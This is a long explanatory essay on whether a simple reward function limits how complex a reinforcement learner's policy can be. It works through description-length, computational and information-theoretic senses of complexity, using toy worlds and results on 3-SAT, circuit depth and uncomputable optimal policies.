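# Does the complexity of a reward function limit the complexity of what a reinforcement learner can learn?

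## What does it mean to say that a reward function limits what an agent can learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent may be a program that plays a board game, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model that writes code. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher totals, without being shown the right action at each step. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Because this rule sets the agent's task, it might also limit what the agent can learn. If it does, a simple rule can train only simple behaviour, and complex behaviour requires a complex rule.

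### A building with 1,000 rooms

Suppose an agent moves through a building of 1,000 rooms, each with four numbered doors. At every step the agent is in one room (its state), picks a door (its action) and comes out in some room. The same door can lead to different rooms, so door 2 of room 17 might lead to room 40 nine times in ten and to room 805 otherwise. The environment is everything that determines what the agent observes after it acts, which here means where each of the 4,000 doors leads and how often. One room is the goal, and the reward function assigns 1 to every step that ends there and 0 to every other step.

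A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action given what it has observed. In this building, the simplest kind of policy is a table with one door number for each room. There are 4^1000 such tables, so specifying one takes 2,000 bits, two for each room. Specifying the reward function takes only about 10 bits, enough to name the room, if we already know that it has the form "1 in one room, 0 elsewhere".

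Training aims at a high total reward over time. If the run never ends, the plain sum can be infinite, so designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ = 0.99 and one of the goal room's doors always leads straight back into it, an agent that enters the goal on its first step and stays there collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. An agent that enters on its tenth step collects about 91, and one that enters on its fiftieth collects about 61. Discounting makes quicker routes earn more, even though the reward function contains nothing about speed.

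An optimal policy is one whose expected total reward no other policy exceeds in the given environment ("expected" because the doors involve chance). Write V(s) for the best expected total that any policy can collect from room s onwards. These values satisfy

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next rooms s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that door a of room s leads to s′. In words, the best total from a room is what its best door yields: the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from wherever the door leads. Anyone who knew V and P could read off an optimal policy by taking, in each room, the door that attains the maximum. The reward r is one short term in this equation, while P stands for 4,000 separate lists of probabilities.

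A learner starts without knowing P. It tries doors and keeps estimates of how well each one turns out. Until it reaches the goal by chance, every reward is 0 and it has no reason to prefer any door. After the first success, the estimates rise for the room it came from, then for the rooms that lead there, and so on backwards. When training stops, the table may be good for the rooms that the agent visited often and arbitrary for the rest. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table and can only approximate the best choices. The learned policy can therefore be much worse than the optimal one, so a "limit on what an agent can learn" might mean a limit on the policy that the reward function singles out or on the policy that training reaches.

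### The argument for a limit

The argument has pieces that turn up in different writers' work. Put together, in a reconstruction that none of them gives as a whole, it has six steps:

1. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward function pays for.
2. A simple reward function distinguishes few behaviours from one another.
3. So the agent's behaviour can be no more complex than its reward function.
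4. Rich behaviour therefore needs a rich reward function.
5. People cannot write reward functions that rich.
6. So reward specification, the work of producing a reward function whose optimal policy does what the designer wants, is the bottleneck of reinforcement learning.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which covers the family of mathematical models that includes the 1,000-room building, illustrates step 1. It describes reinforcement learning as an engineering tool that "compiles" a reward function into behaviour, so that the programmer's main job is to write the reward function faithfully. This comparison doesn't support step 3, though, because compilers routinely turn a short source file into a much longer machine program.

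Step 2 seems plausible at first because, if the doors are reliable, two routes that reach the goal on the same step earn the same total, whichever rooms they pass through. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that, for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward captures the task. A Markov reward depends only on the present situation, so it is the same for a tenth visit to a room as for the first. But this limit comes from the form of the reward function and has little to do with its simplicity. A Markov reward with a different random number for each of the 1,000 rooms also ignores which rooms the agent has already visited.

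The phrase "few behaviours" is ambiguous. A reward with two values sorts single steps into two classes, but policies earn totals over many steps, and those totals can differ in endless ways. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied worlds like the building, with n states, m actions and chancy outcomes. They prove that in almost every such world, any two different policy tables earn different expected totals, as long as the reward is not the same in every state. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of worlds, though buildings with perfectly reliable doors are often among them. Many of the differences will be far too small for a learner to notice, but the 10-bit reward function still ranks all 4^1000 tables in nearly every building, so step 3 cannot rely on step 2 alone.

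The later steps have more defenders. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, asks how the diversity and complexity of agents' behaviour can grow if designing a reward for each new goal takes significant human effort. One of his cases fits step 4 well. Sony AI trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo and rewarded it for progress along the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned it that reward without risking a collision. The team then added a separate reward for passing, which helped the agent learn to overtake.

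*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) states step 5 bluntly, saying that designing a reward function by hand is "incredibly difficult or impossible" once goals and environments are complex enough. But that claim is about complex goals, while step 4 is about complex behaviour, which can also serve a simple goal. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* adds that accurate rewards are often easy to write in sparse form, where the agent earns something only at a rare event such as capturing the king, but are then hard to learn from. Dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps, are easier to learn from but harder to get right. For tasks where a sparse reward is easy to write, people can therefore write an adequate reward function, but the agent will have difficulty learning from it.

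*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a case for step 6 that does not rely on step 3. According to this thesis, most published research improves the algorithms that maximise a given reward function and does not address where the function comes from. In practice, designers revise the function several times, with a costly training run after each revision, and correct specification matters more as agents become more capable. All of this could hold even if policies were vastly more complex than the reward functions used to train them, so the conclusion might be true even if the argument fails.

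### Short goals and long means

It is at least as natural to think that a simple reward can teach something complex. "Win at chess" is three words, but learning to do it takes years. Similarly, in Mathewson's account, the program that mastered Go received a reward of 0 at every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward was simple partly because the rules already defined a win. Mathewson notes that rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, and the program's designers had to adopt one that gives a computable score for any finished game.

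The classic illustration of this intuition comes from Herbert Simon's *The Psychology of Thinking*. An ant crosses a beach towards its nest, veering around pebbles and up the sides of small dunes. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes the complexity to the surface of the beach and regards the ant as quite simple. He proposes the same for human thinking, though he counts a person's memory, full of stored information, as part of the environment more than as part of the person. A trained policy is also largely stored information about an environment, so the agent is simple if we count the policy as part of the environment, but as complicated as whatever it has absorbed if we count the policy as part of the agent.

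Inverse reinforcement learning builds on the same intuition. Its algorithms infer a reward function that accounts for an expert's observed behavior. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive and explain them in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One reason to recover the reward function rather than just copy the expert's actions is that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell put it in a remark quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) also expect simple objectives to go with complex ways of achieving them. The "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues extends the idea to intelligence in general.

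Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information an optimal policy gives about the environment. Suppose someone knows nothing about where the doors lead, and represents that ignorance by treating all possible lists of probabilities as equally likely. If they then learn which policy table is optimal, they gain exactly n log m bits, where n is the number of rooms and m is the number of doors in each. For 1,000 rooms and four doors, that is 2,000 bits. The figure is the same for every reward function that is not constant, so the choice of goal room doesn't change how much they learn about the doors. But the result depends on that starting assumption. It is an average over all possible buildings, most of which have no pattern, and a real building with numbered corridors might have an optimal policy that fits in a sentence.

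### Three senses of "complex"

Part of the conflict between the two intuitions comes from the word "complex", which has at least three meanings in this debate.

The first is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The policy "door 3 in every room" has 1,000 entries, but a one-line program can output it. If someone instead fills in the table by tossing coins, almost certainly no program much shorter than 2,000 bits will reproduce it. In this sense, step 3 means that K(policy) exceeds K(reward function) by no more than a small constant. This is still ambiguous, because the program that outputs the policy might be given a description of the environment that doesn't count toward its length, or it might have to contain one. The claim is much stronger in the second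 case.

Computational complexity is the time, circuit size or network size needed to compute a function, however short its description. Feng and Zhong's *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* uses time complexity and circuit complexity to compare how hard it is to represent an environment, its optimal policy and its optimal values. In chess, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but no existing computer could finish running it. Under this measure, step 3 claims that if the reward takes little computation, some optimal policy does too. Checking for checkmate takes a computer very little time, but chess does not refute the claim, because exhaustive search is only one way to choose moves and a faster perfect method might exist.

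Reward information is the number of bits that the reward signal conveys to the learner during training. The usual example is a large language model, which first learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text and later undergoes reinforcement learning on tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares the two stages. Prediction provides up to log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens, or almost 17 bits if V is 100,000. Reinforcement learning often provides a single bit, success or failure, after an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the building, each step gives a reward of 0 or 1, which conveys at most one bit, and far less when a 0 is almost certain. Under this measure, step 3 is the claim that a learner cannot take on more complexity than the reward signal has delivered, so an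 arbitrary 2,000-bit table would need at least 2,000 steps of reward. The agent also sees which room each door leads to, and the claim depends on whether those observations count.

These are three separate claims, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another. The coin-toss table has a long description, but using it takes a single lookup. The exhaustive chess program is short but takes too much computation to run. A reward function might be long because it lists a different random number for each room in a wing that the agent never enters, in which case the agent would never observe those numbers.

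The difference also affects the argument after step 3. Step 5 is mainly about description length, because people write reward functions as text or code. If the real constraint were the number of bits received in training, the remedy would be more feedback or more informative feedback, which a short rule can sometimes supply. For example, "minus the number of doors between here and the goal" takes one line to write and gives a graded score at every time step.

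## Does a short reward function imply a short description of the policy?

In terms of description length, step 3 of the argument is that K(policy) exceeds K(reward function) by at most a small constant. A similar claim is true and has a short proof, but it needs an extra term for the environment, which can be far larger than the term for the reward.

### A program that prints the optimal policy

Suppose that all the probabilities and rewards in the 1,000-room building are fractions, and so is γ, so that a computer can handle them exactly. We can then write a program with four parts:

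- R, which returns the reward for any room
- E, which returns the probability that a given door leads to a given room
- a planner, which goes through all 4^1000 policy tables, computes what each one earns on average from every room, and keeps those that no other table beats from any room
- a rule for ties, which prints the first of the remaining tables in numerical order

At least one table always remains, because in a finite world of this kind some table is best from every room at once. The planner and the rule for ties are the same text for every building and every goal, so together they have a constant length c. If we use the shortest possible programs for R and E, then

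K(policy) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + c

γ counts as part of R. The computer also has to detect where R ends and E begins. This adds no length if K counts only "self-delimiting" programs, where no valid program is the beginning of another. Otherwise it adds a small term that grows with the logarithm of K(R). The program could not finish in practice, since 4^1000 is about 10^602, but description length doesn't include running time.

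The bound is useless for the 1,000-room building, because even a compact planner might take 500 characters of code, or 4,000 bits, while the whole table takes only 2,000. The bound starts to matter in larger worlds, because the planner stays the same size while the table grows. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 rooms where doors 1 to 4 always lead north, east, south and west, the table takes two million bits. But a few lines of code can describe the grid and 20 bits are enough to identify the goal, so some optimal policy must have a description of a few thousand bits. This grid also has an obvious policy with an even shorter description, which is to walk north or south to the goal's row and then east or west to the goal.

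The bound shows that some optimal policy has a short description, but a learner may end up with a different optimal policy whose description is much longer. In 998,001 of the grid's million rooms, two doors are equally good, because the agent has to move both vertically and horizontally and can do so in either order. The bound covers the policy that a short tie-breaking rule picks out. A table that settles each of these choices by a coin toss is also optimal, but it almost certainly has no description much shorter than 998,001 bits. Similarly, the equation sin x = 0 is short, and its solutions include kπ for every whole number k. Most of these solutions have very long descriptions, though x = 0 has a short one.

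Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a bound of this form for deterministic worlds. The simplest sequence of actions that earns the highest possible reward over t steps has a description length of at most that of the environment, plus K(t), plus a constant. The proof again uses an exhaustive search, in which a program simulates every possible sequence for t steps and keeps the best. The bound includes K(t) because the program has to specify how many steps to simulate. He concluded that simple environments cannot have complex optimal action sequences. This resembles step 3, but it requires both the reward and the world to be simple, because his "environment" includes the reward function and any other agents.

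He proved the same bound for policies, and gave a good reason to prefer them to action sequences. Suppose the agent observes a random string of bits and earns reward by repeating each one. Its actions also form a random string, which has no short description, but the policy "copy what you see" is short. The example also shows that an environment with a long description doesn't guarantee a policy with a long description. And a designer may not need the best policy. In an illustrative plot by Hernández-Orallo, the best policy has a complexity of 30, while others that score almost as well have a complexity of 14.

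Many people find the bound hard to believe when the goal is grand, partly because the bound uses "simple" to mean only that something has a short description. An agent that set out to fill the galaxy with some substance would need starships, fusion power and a way to deal with any civilisation it met, so calling its plan simple seems absurd. The four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map) takes one sentence to state, and its known proofs are very long. But a short program can print a proof by listing all possible strings of symbols in order and checking each one, so the proof is simple in this sense, even though it was hard to find.

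The intuition is also partly correct. A real plan for crossing the galaxy depends on an enormous amount of information about where the stars are and what the rival civilisations do. The plan might therefore have a long description, but the length would come from K(E), not from the goal.

### Policies that no program can print

The proof assumes that the environment is computable and that some program can solve the planning problem exactly. The building with fractional probabilities meets both conditions. In worlds with unlimited histories, the optimal policy can be uncomputable even when the environment is computable.

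Suppose an agent sees a number n and then permanently chooses door 1 or door 2. The environment runs the nth computer program, one step at a time. The agent earns 1 at every step, unless the program halts at that step and outputs the number of the agent's door, in which case the agent earns 0. Both the reward and the environment have short descriptions. An optimal policy must avoid the door whose number the program outputs, if there is one, and no program can do this for every n. If one could, someone could write a new program that runs the policy on the new program's own number and then outputs the door the policy chose, which would make that choice wrong.

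The agent loses very little reward through this failure. With γ = 0.99, all rewards after step 917 add up to less than 0.01. A planner can therefore run the nth program for 917 steps, avoid a door if those steps give a reason to, and otherwise choose either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that if the environment and the discounting are known and computable, a program can find a policy within any chosen distance ε of the optimum. For the exact optimum, the thesis proves only that a program can keep revising its guess and eventually be right, though nobody may be able to tell when it has finished. The difficulty comes from ties, because more precise calculation will eventually show which of two actions is better if they differ, but may never confirm that they are equal. The bound therefore still holds for nearly optimal policies, with a few extra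 bits to specify ε.

The same thesis proves that the policy of AIXI, an idealised agent that can be defined in a sentence or two, is never computable. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and maximises its average reward across them. If its policy were computable, a program could generate an environment that gave a reward of 0 while the agent followed this policy and 1 forever after it deviated. AIXI would learn to predict this environment and would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

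A game with a simple reward can lack a computable optimal policy. Biderman (2020) studied the commercial card game *Magic: the Gathering*, where the reward can be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick had already built a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, out of cards. This means no program can always determine the winner, even when every remaining move is forced. Biderman added a phase in which the two players take turns choosing numbers before the machine starts. To win, a player must then work out whether arithmetic statements such as "there is a number such that for every number there is another…" are true, with as many alternations between "there is" and "for every" as there are turns. The construction works with tournament-legal decks and does not rely on luck or hidden cards. Ignoring the distant future does not make the problem computable,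 because a win counts in full however late it comes.

### Trained policies

A trained policy is rarely optimal, but training is also a computation, so a similar bound holds. Anyone who reruns the same training code with the same reward, environment, random seeds and initial weights (the numbers in the network before training) will get the same policy:

K(trained policy) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(training code) + K(seeds) + K(initial weights) + c

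This assumes that the computation is exactly repeatable. On large clusters of chips, the order of additions can vary from run to run and change the last digits of the results. The program would then also have to include a record of those variations.

Suppose a chess program learns by playing against itself. Its reward function, a test for checkmate, takes 100 bytes, its training code (including the rules of chess) takes 50,000 bytes, and the finished network takes a billion bytes. If a short seed generates the initial weights, the network has a description of little more than 50,000 bytes, which is 500 times longer than the reward function and 20,000 times shorter than the network. An ordinary compression program would not shrink the network to anywhere near that size, because the only obvious way to recover the network from the short description is to repeat the training.

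Nobody can write out E for a robot in the physical world. But the world affects training only through what the robot observes, so a log of its observations and rewards can replace E in the program. A camera that records one megabyte per second produces about 86 gigabytes a day. Much of this data might be repetitive, but the reward function is still negligible by comparison.

For a language model, the initial weights may be the largest term, since reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on human text. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each take up 160 billion bits. Their shortest description may be much smaller, but it still has to include whatever the network learned from the text. Suppose the model then trains with the reward "1 if the code passes its tests, otherwise 0". Afterwards it can still write a letter in French, although the reward function contains no French.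 We therefore learn almost nothing about what reinforcement learning added by comparing this one-line reward with everything the finished model can do.

### Why the reward alone gives no bound

The bound fails without the environment term. Suppose the reward is still 1 in room 1 and 0 everywhere else, and we fill in a policy table by tossing a coin 2,000 times. We then design the building so that, in each room, the door listed in the table leads to room 1 and the other three lead to room 2. An agent that follows the table earns 1 at every step. If it picks any other door, it earns 0 on that step and gains nothing later, so the coin-toss table is the only optimal policy.

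The reward function here takes 10 bits to describe, and the policy takes almost 2,000. With a million rooms, the reward function would take 20 bits and the policy two million. We can make the gap as large as we like by adding rooms, so no formula based on K(R) alone can limit K(policy). The full bound still holds, because anyone with a description of this building can recover the table by noting which door in each room leads to room 1.

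This building is contrived, but Harwood and colleagues showed that long policies are typical when nothing is known about the doors. Their figure of n log m bits depends on two facts. Ties are rare, so almost every building has exactly one optimal table, and every table is optimal in an equal share of buildings.

To see why the shares are equal, suppose two tables disagree in some rooms, and in each of those rooms we swap the destinations of the two doors they list. An agent that follows the second table in the altered building then moves exactly as an agent that follows the first table did in the original. The swap therefore turns every building in which the first table is optimal into one in which the second is, and it preserves volume. So the 4^1000 tables divide the space of buildings into 4^1000 equal parts, and learning which part contains the real building provides log₂ 4^1000 = 2,000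 bits. With two rooms and two doors in each, there would be four tables, each optimal in a quarter of all buildings, and learning which one is optimal would provide 2 bits.

The swap works equally well for every goal room, so all tables are equally likely whichever room is the goal. Someone who sees the optimal table without knowing where the doors lead therefore learns nothing about which room is the goal, and all 2,000 bits are about the building.

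The theorem covers discounted totals, totals over a fixed number of steps and long-run averages. Harwood and colleagues also extend it to cases where some buildings are likelier than others, provided that relabelling the doors doesn't change the probabilities. The grid fails this condition because door 1 always leads north, and its short optimal policy relies on that regularity. The theorem applies only to optimal policies that have no memory and never choose at random.

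Harwood and colleagues left a version based on program length to future work, but a simple counting argument gives the description length of a typical optimal table. There are 2^2000 tables and fewer than 2^1990 programs shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a program that short. Since every table is equally likely to be optimal, the optimal policy for a randomly drawn building has a more than 99.9% chance of needing at least 1,990 bits, whichever room is the goal.

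### What a short reward does limit

Step 3 is partly right. If the environment, the planner and the rule for ties are fixed, each reward function leads to exactly one policy, so the designer cannot obtain more policies than there are reward functions. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so there are fewer than 2^(b+1) programs of at most b bits. **Reward functions of at most b bits therefore lead to fewer than 2^(b+1) policies.** With at most 10 bits, the designer can obtain at most 2,047 of the 4^1000 tables.

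In terms of program length, this is

K(policy | E) ≤ K(R) + c

where K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y for free. Step 3 is therefore true if a description of the environment doesn't count towards the length of the policy, and false if it does.

A short reward function limits which behaviours a designer can select, but not how complex those behaviours are. Similarly, a reader can use a short shelf mark to find a very long book, but can find at most 1,000 different books in a library with 1,000 shelf marks. A designer who names a goal room chooses among at most 1,000 policies, and in a typical building almost all of them have descriptions of nearly 2,000 bits.

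The reward function needs more bits when the designer's wishes are more specific. Suppose the agent should reach room 40 without entering room 500, where somebody is asleep. Adding a penalty for room 500 takes about 10 bits to name the room and a few more to set the penalty's size. At the other extreme, the designer may want the agent to take a particular door in every room, for reasons unrelated to any goal. By the same counting as before, more than 99.9% of tables need a reward of at least 1,990 bits. Step 4, that rich behaviour needs a rich reward, holds for these arbitrary behaviours but not for behaviour that is complicated only because the building is.

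The designer can also change the training environment to obtain more policies without writing a longer reward. The same 10-bit reward will produce a different policy in a building with different doors, or in a game with a different opponent.

### Rewards as long as the policy

A designer who already has a complete table can make an agent follow it simply by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent picks the listed door and 0 otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward in an argument about inferring what people want. The reward works in every building, because only an agent that follows the table from every starting room can get 1 at every step.

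The description lengths of this reward function and the policy differ by at most a constant, because a line or two of code turns the table into the reward function, and we can recover the table by checking which door gives a reward of 1 in each room. No policy therefore needs a reward function much longer than itself, and many need only a far shorter one. The obedience reward is rarely useful in practice, because the designer must already know what the agent should do in every room.

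Selecting a set of policies can be harder than selecting one. Suppose a designer would accept "door 1 everywhere" or "door 2 everywhere", but no mixture of the two. If both policies are optimal under some Markov reward, then both doors are optimal choices in every room, so every mixture is optimal too. The task takes one line to describe, but no Markov reward of any length captures it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* provides algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task, or correctly determine that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

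Some other short instructions become long when a designer turns them into rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". This concerns what the agent could do, whereas an ordinary reward depends on what it actually does. An ordinary reward can express the instruction in any one known environment, but the designer has to list all the states from which a return is possible. For a building with 1,000 rooms, the list could take up to 1,000 bits, and it would be wrong in most other buildings. The paper proves that no single reward function expresses such a task in every environment. Its objection to such lists is that writing them requires detailed knowledge of the environment, while much of the point of reinforcement learning is to work in unknown ones. A program with access to E could compute the list in a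 few lines, so the additional bits are information about the environment that the designer must copy into the reward function.

A long reward function can also lead to a short policy. A person could have all the ordinary human values but also want to fill the universe with a single blissful substance, and this desire could outweigh the rest by orders of magnitude. As long as he can't fulfill it, he behaves much like anyone else. If he gave his values to an agent that could act on them, the universe would become monotonous, even though his values are slightly more complex than other people's. Similarly, if every room in the building other than the goal had its own random reward, too small to ever change which door is best, the description of the reward function would grow by thousands of bits but the optimal policy would stay the same.

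## Can a reward that is easy to compute call for a policy that is hard to compute?

The bound on description length also covers programs that would never finish running, which are no use to an agent that has to act. Suppose the goal room has a lock controlled by 100 switches. A notice on the door lists 100 conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on", and the door opens when the switches meet all of them. One line of code can describe a policy that works for any notice. It goes through the possible settings of the switches until it finds one that meets the conditions, then uses it. But there are 2^100 settings, and a computer that checked a billion per second could need 40 trillion years.

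The agent could store answers instead of searching for them. It needs only one 100-bit answer if the notice never changes, but if the notice can change, it needs an answer for each of about 10^611 possible notices, which no memory could hold. It therefore needs a shortcut, a method much faster than the search and much smaller than a table of stored answers. The reward is still easy to compute, because a person can check one setting against the 100 conditions in a few minutes. Applied to computation, step 3 amounts to the claim that a reward this easy to compute guarantees a shortcut.

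### Satisfying a formula

Feng and Zhong built a decision process from a problem of this kind called 3-SAT. The conditions are the n clauses of a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. Each clause lists three requirements, such as "x₁ is 1" or "x₃ is 0", and a setting of the variables satisfies the clause if it meets at least one of them. The problem is to decide whether any setting satisfies all the clauses.

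The state consists of the formula, the current setting of the variables and a counter. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and a run goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the formula. Action 0 gives up and action 1 starts an attempt.
2. If the agent gives up, its later actions make no difference, and it earns 0.5 at the last step.
3. In an attempt, the next n actions set the n variables, one after another.
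4. At the last step of an attempt, the agent earns 1 if the setting satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise.

With n = 3, the formula might be

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

The setting 1, 0, 1 fails the middle clause and gets a reward of 0, while 1, 0, 0 satisfies all three clauses and gets a reward of 1. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute this reward by checking all the clauses at once. Feng and Zhong prove that such circuits can compute both the reward and the transitions with a polynomial number of gates (at most some fixed power of n) and a number of layers that does not grow with n.

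The optimal policy starts an attempt if some setting satisfies the formula and gives up otherwise, because a successful attempt earns 1, giving up earns 0.5, and a failed attempt earns 0. A fast (polynomial-time) method for computing this first action for every formula would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, that would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

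In worlds where actions have predictable results, runs are short, and a computer can quickly simulate each step and compute its reward, step 3 is true exactly if P = NP. If P = NP, a fast program could find the best sequence of actions in any of these worlds. If P ≠ NP, the 3-SAT process is a counterexample. The reward and the environment are both easy to compute here, so the difficulty comes only from searching for a good sequence of actions. In the coin-toss building, by contrast, the 2,000 bits came from the environment, which contained the whole table.

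Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on a conjecture, that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n, if games can go on indefinitely. Testing for checkmate on the same board takes only polynomial time. **For computation time, step 3 is therefore false in general.** The proof doesn't cover the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

These results concern perfect policies and the hardest cases. A random formula with as many clauses as variables almost always has a satisfying setting when n is large, and simple methods find one quickly. An agent that saw only such formulas could therefore earn nearly 1 per run with an easy policy. That policy would fail on formulas built to be difficult.

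### Knowing what to do and knowing how well it will go

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn the Q-function rather than learning a policy directly. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the building, an agent that knows Q can act optimally by choosing whichever of the four doors has the highest Q-value.

Feng and Zhong propose an ordering in which the model (the reward function and the transitions together) is the easiest to represent, the optimal policy is harder, and the optimal value function (Q) is the hardest. In the 3-SAT process, the policy is harder to represent than the model. To show that the value function can be harder to represent than the policy, they use a process where the agent receives a circuit of n nodes whose values are all unknown. Each action picks a node, and the environment fills in its value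 if its inputs are already known. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the output node's value is 1. A good policy only has to keep picking nodes whose inputs are known, but predicting the reward at the start requires working out the whole circuit.

Some of their conclusions depend on conjectures about TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size that can also include gates that take a majority vote. A neural network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can't solve problems outside this class in a single pass.

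| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| In both processes, small constant-depth circuits compute the reward and the transitions | Proved |
| No polynomial-time program computes the optimal policy for the 3-SAT process | P ≠ NP |
| No network of the kind described represents that policy | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| No network of the kind described represents the value function of the circuit process | TC⁰ ≠ P |

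Both conjectures about TC⁰ were unproved when Feng and Zhong published in 2024. The limit these conjectures imply applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers runs its network many times, so the limit doesn't apply to its final answer. P ≠ NP would still rule out a policy that is fast on every formula.

One part of the ordering holds whenever there are not too many actions. The optimal policy is then never much harder to compute than the Q-function, because a small circuit can compare the actions' values and pick the best. But the model can be harder than the policy. Feng and Zhong give the example of a world with complicated transitions where the reward is always 0, so every policy is optimal. They consider such cases pathological, but milder versions seem common. A robot crossing a yard doesn't have to predict how the leaves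 will blow about, although a full model of the yard would include them.

### Lamps and shallow circuits

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proved a gap in complexity between rewards and Q-functions without assuming P ≠ NP. In its simplest example, the state is n bits, which we can picture as a row of lamps. Each action toggles two lamps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever all the lamps are off. A single layer of gates can compute this reward, and the transitions need only a small constant-depth circuit.

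Toggling two lamps changes the number of lit lamps by two or leaves it the same. The agent can therefore reach the reward only if it starts with an even number of lit lamps, so computing the best achievable total also determines whether that number is even. In the 1980s, complexity theorists proved that constant-depth circuits need exponentially many gates to determine whether the number of 1s in their input is even. Small constant-depth circuits therefore cannot compute the optimal Q-function.

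The optimal policy is easy to compute, though. The agent should turn off any two lit lamps. If only one is left, the agent can't earn anything, so any action will do. A small constant-depth circuit can find two lit lamps, so this example doesn't show that an easy reward can require a hard policy.

The main result of Zhu and colleagues covers a broader family of processes. In the basic version, a pointer moves along a row of bits, and the agent either flips the bit under the pointer or moves on. It earns a reward of 1 at each step where the bits match a target pattern and the pointer is at the end. The highest possible total reward depends on how many bits are wrong, and constant-depth circuits need exponential size to count them. But to act well, the agent only needs to compare the current bit with the target. An algorithm that tries to learn the Q-function could therefore do poorly on a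 task whose optimal policy is simple.

The restriction to constant depth also matters. A circuit that combines bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, can check in about 20 rounds whether an even number of a million lamps are lit. Feng and Zhong point out that even networks with a fixed number of layers can represent everything in the pointer processes, including the Q-function.

Both groups ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple robot bodies. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to reproduce the reward, the transitions and the Q-function for five of these bodies. The error was largest for the Q-function for all five bodies. Feng and Zhong also included the policy, and their results agreed with their ordering. But the "optimal" Q-functions that Zhu and colleagues used were estimates from trained agents, so some of their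 irregularity may come from imperfect training more than from the task.

### A world with a single number

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponential gap for the policy itself, again without assuming any conjecture. Their state is a number s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and also adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent gets a reward of 1 when s is at least ½, that is, when its first binary digit is 1, minus a small penalty each time it uses action 1.

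Suppose γ = 0.75, so that H = 4, and s is 0.10110 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the first place in four steps and earns a reward with a discounted value of 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. The fee is about 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of s were already 1, adding 2^−4 after the shift would turn it into 0 and leave the agent worse off. The optimal policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

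This rule can be written in one line, but its graph is jagged. As s rises from 0 to 1, digit H + 1 switches back and forth between 0 and 1, splitting that range into 2^(H+1) intervals. There are 32 intervals for H = 4, and about 2.5 × 10^30 for γ = 0.99. The standard networks studied by Dong and colleagues can only represent functions made of straight pieces, and a network with a single hidden layer of d neurons can produce at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any such policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many neurons.

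A computer that reads the binary digits of s could follow the same policy almost instantly, so the policy is hard only for shallow networks that receive s as a single number. Deeper networks can also produce far more pieces with the same number of neurons. Dong and colleagues tried one type of deep network, which repeats the planning calculation layer by layer, but found it hard to train even in a toy world.

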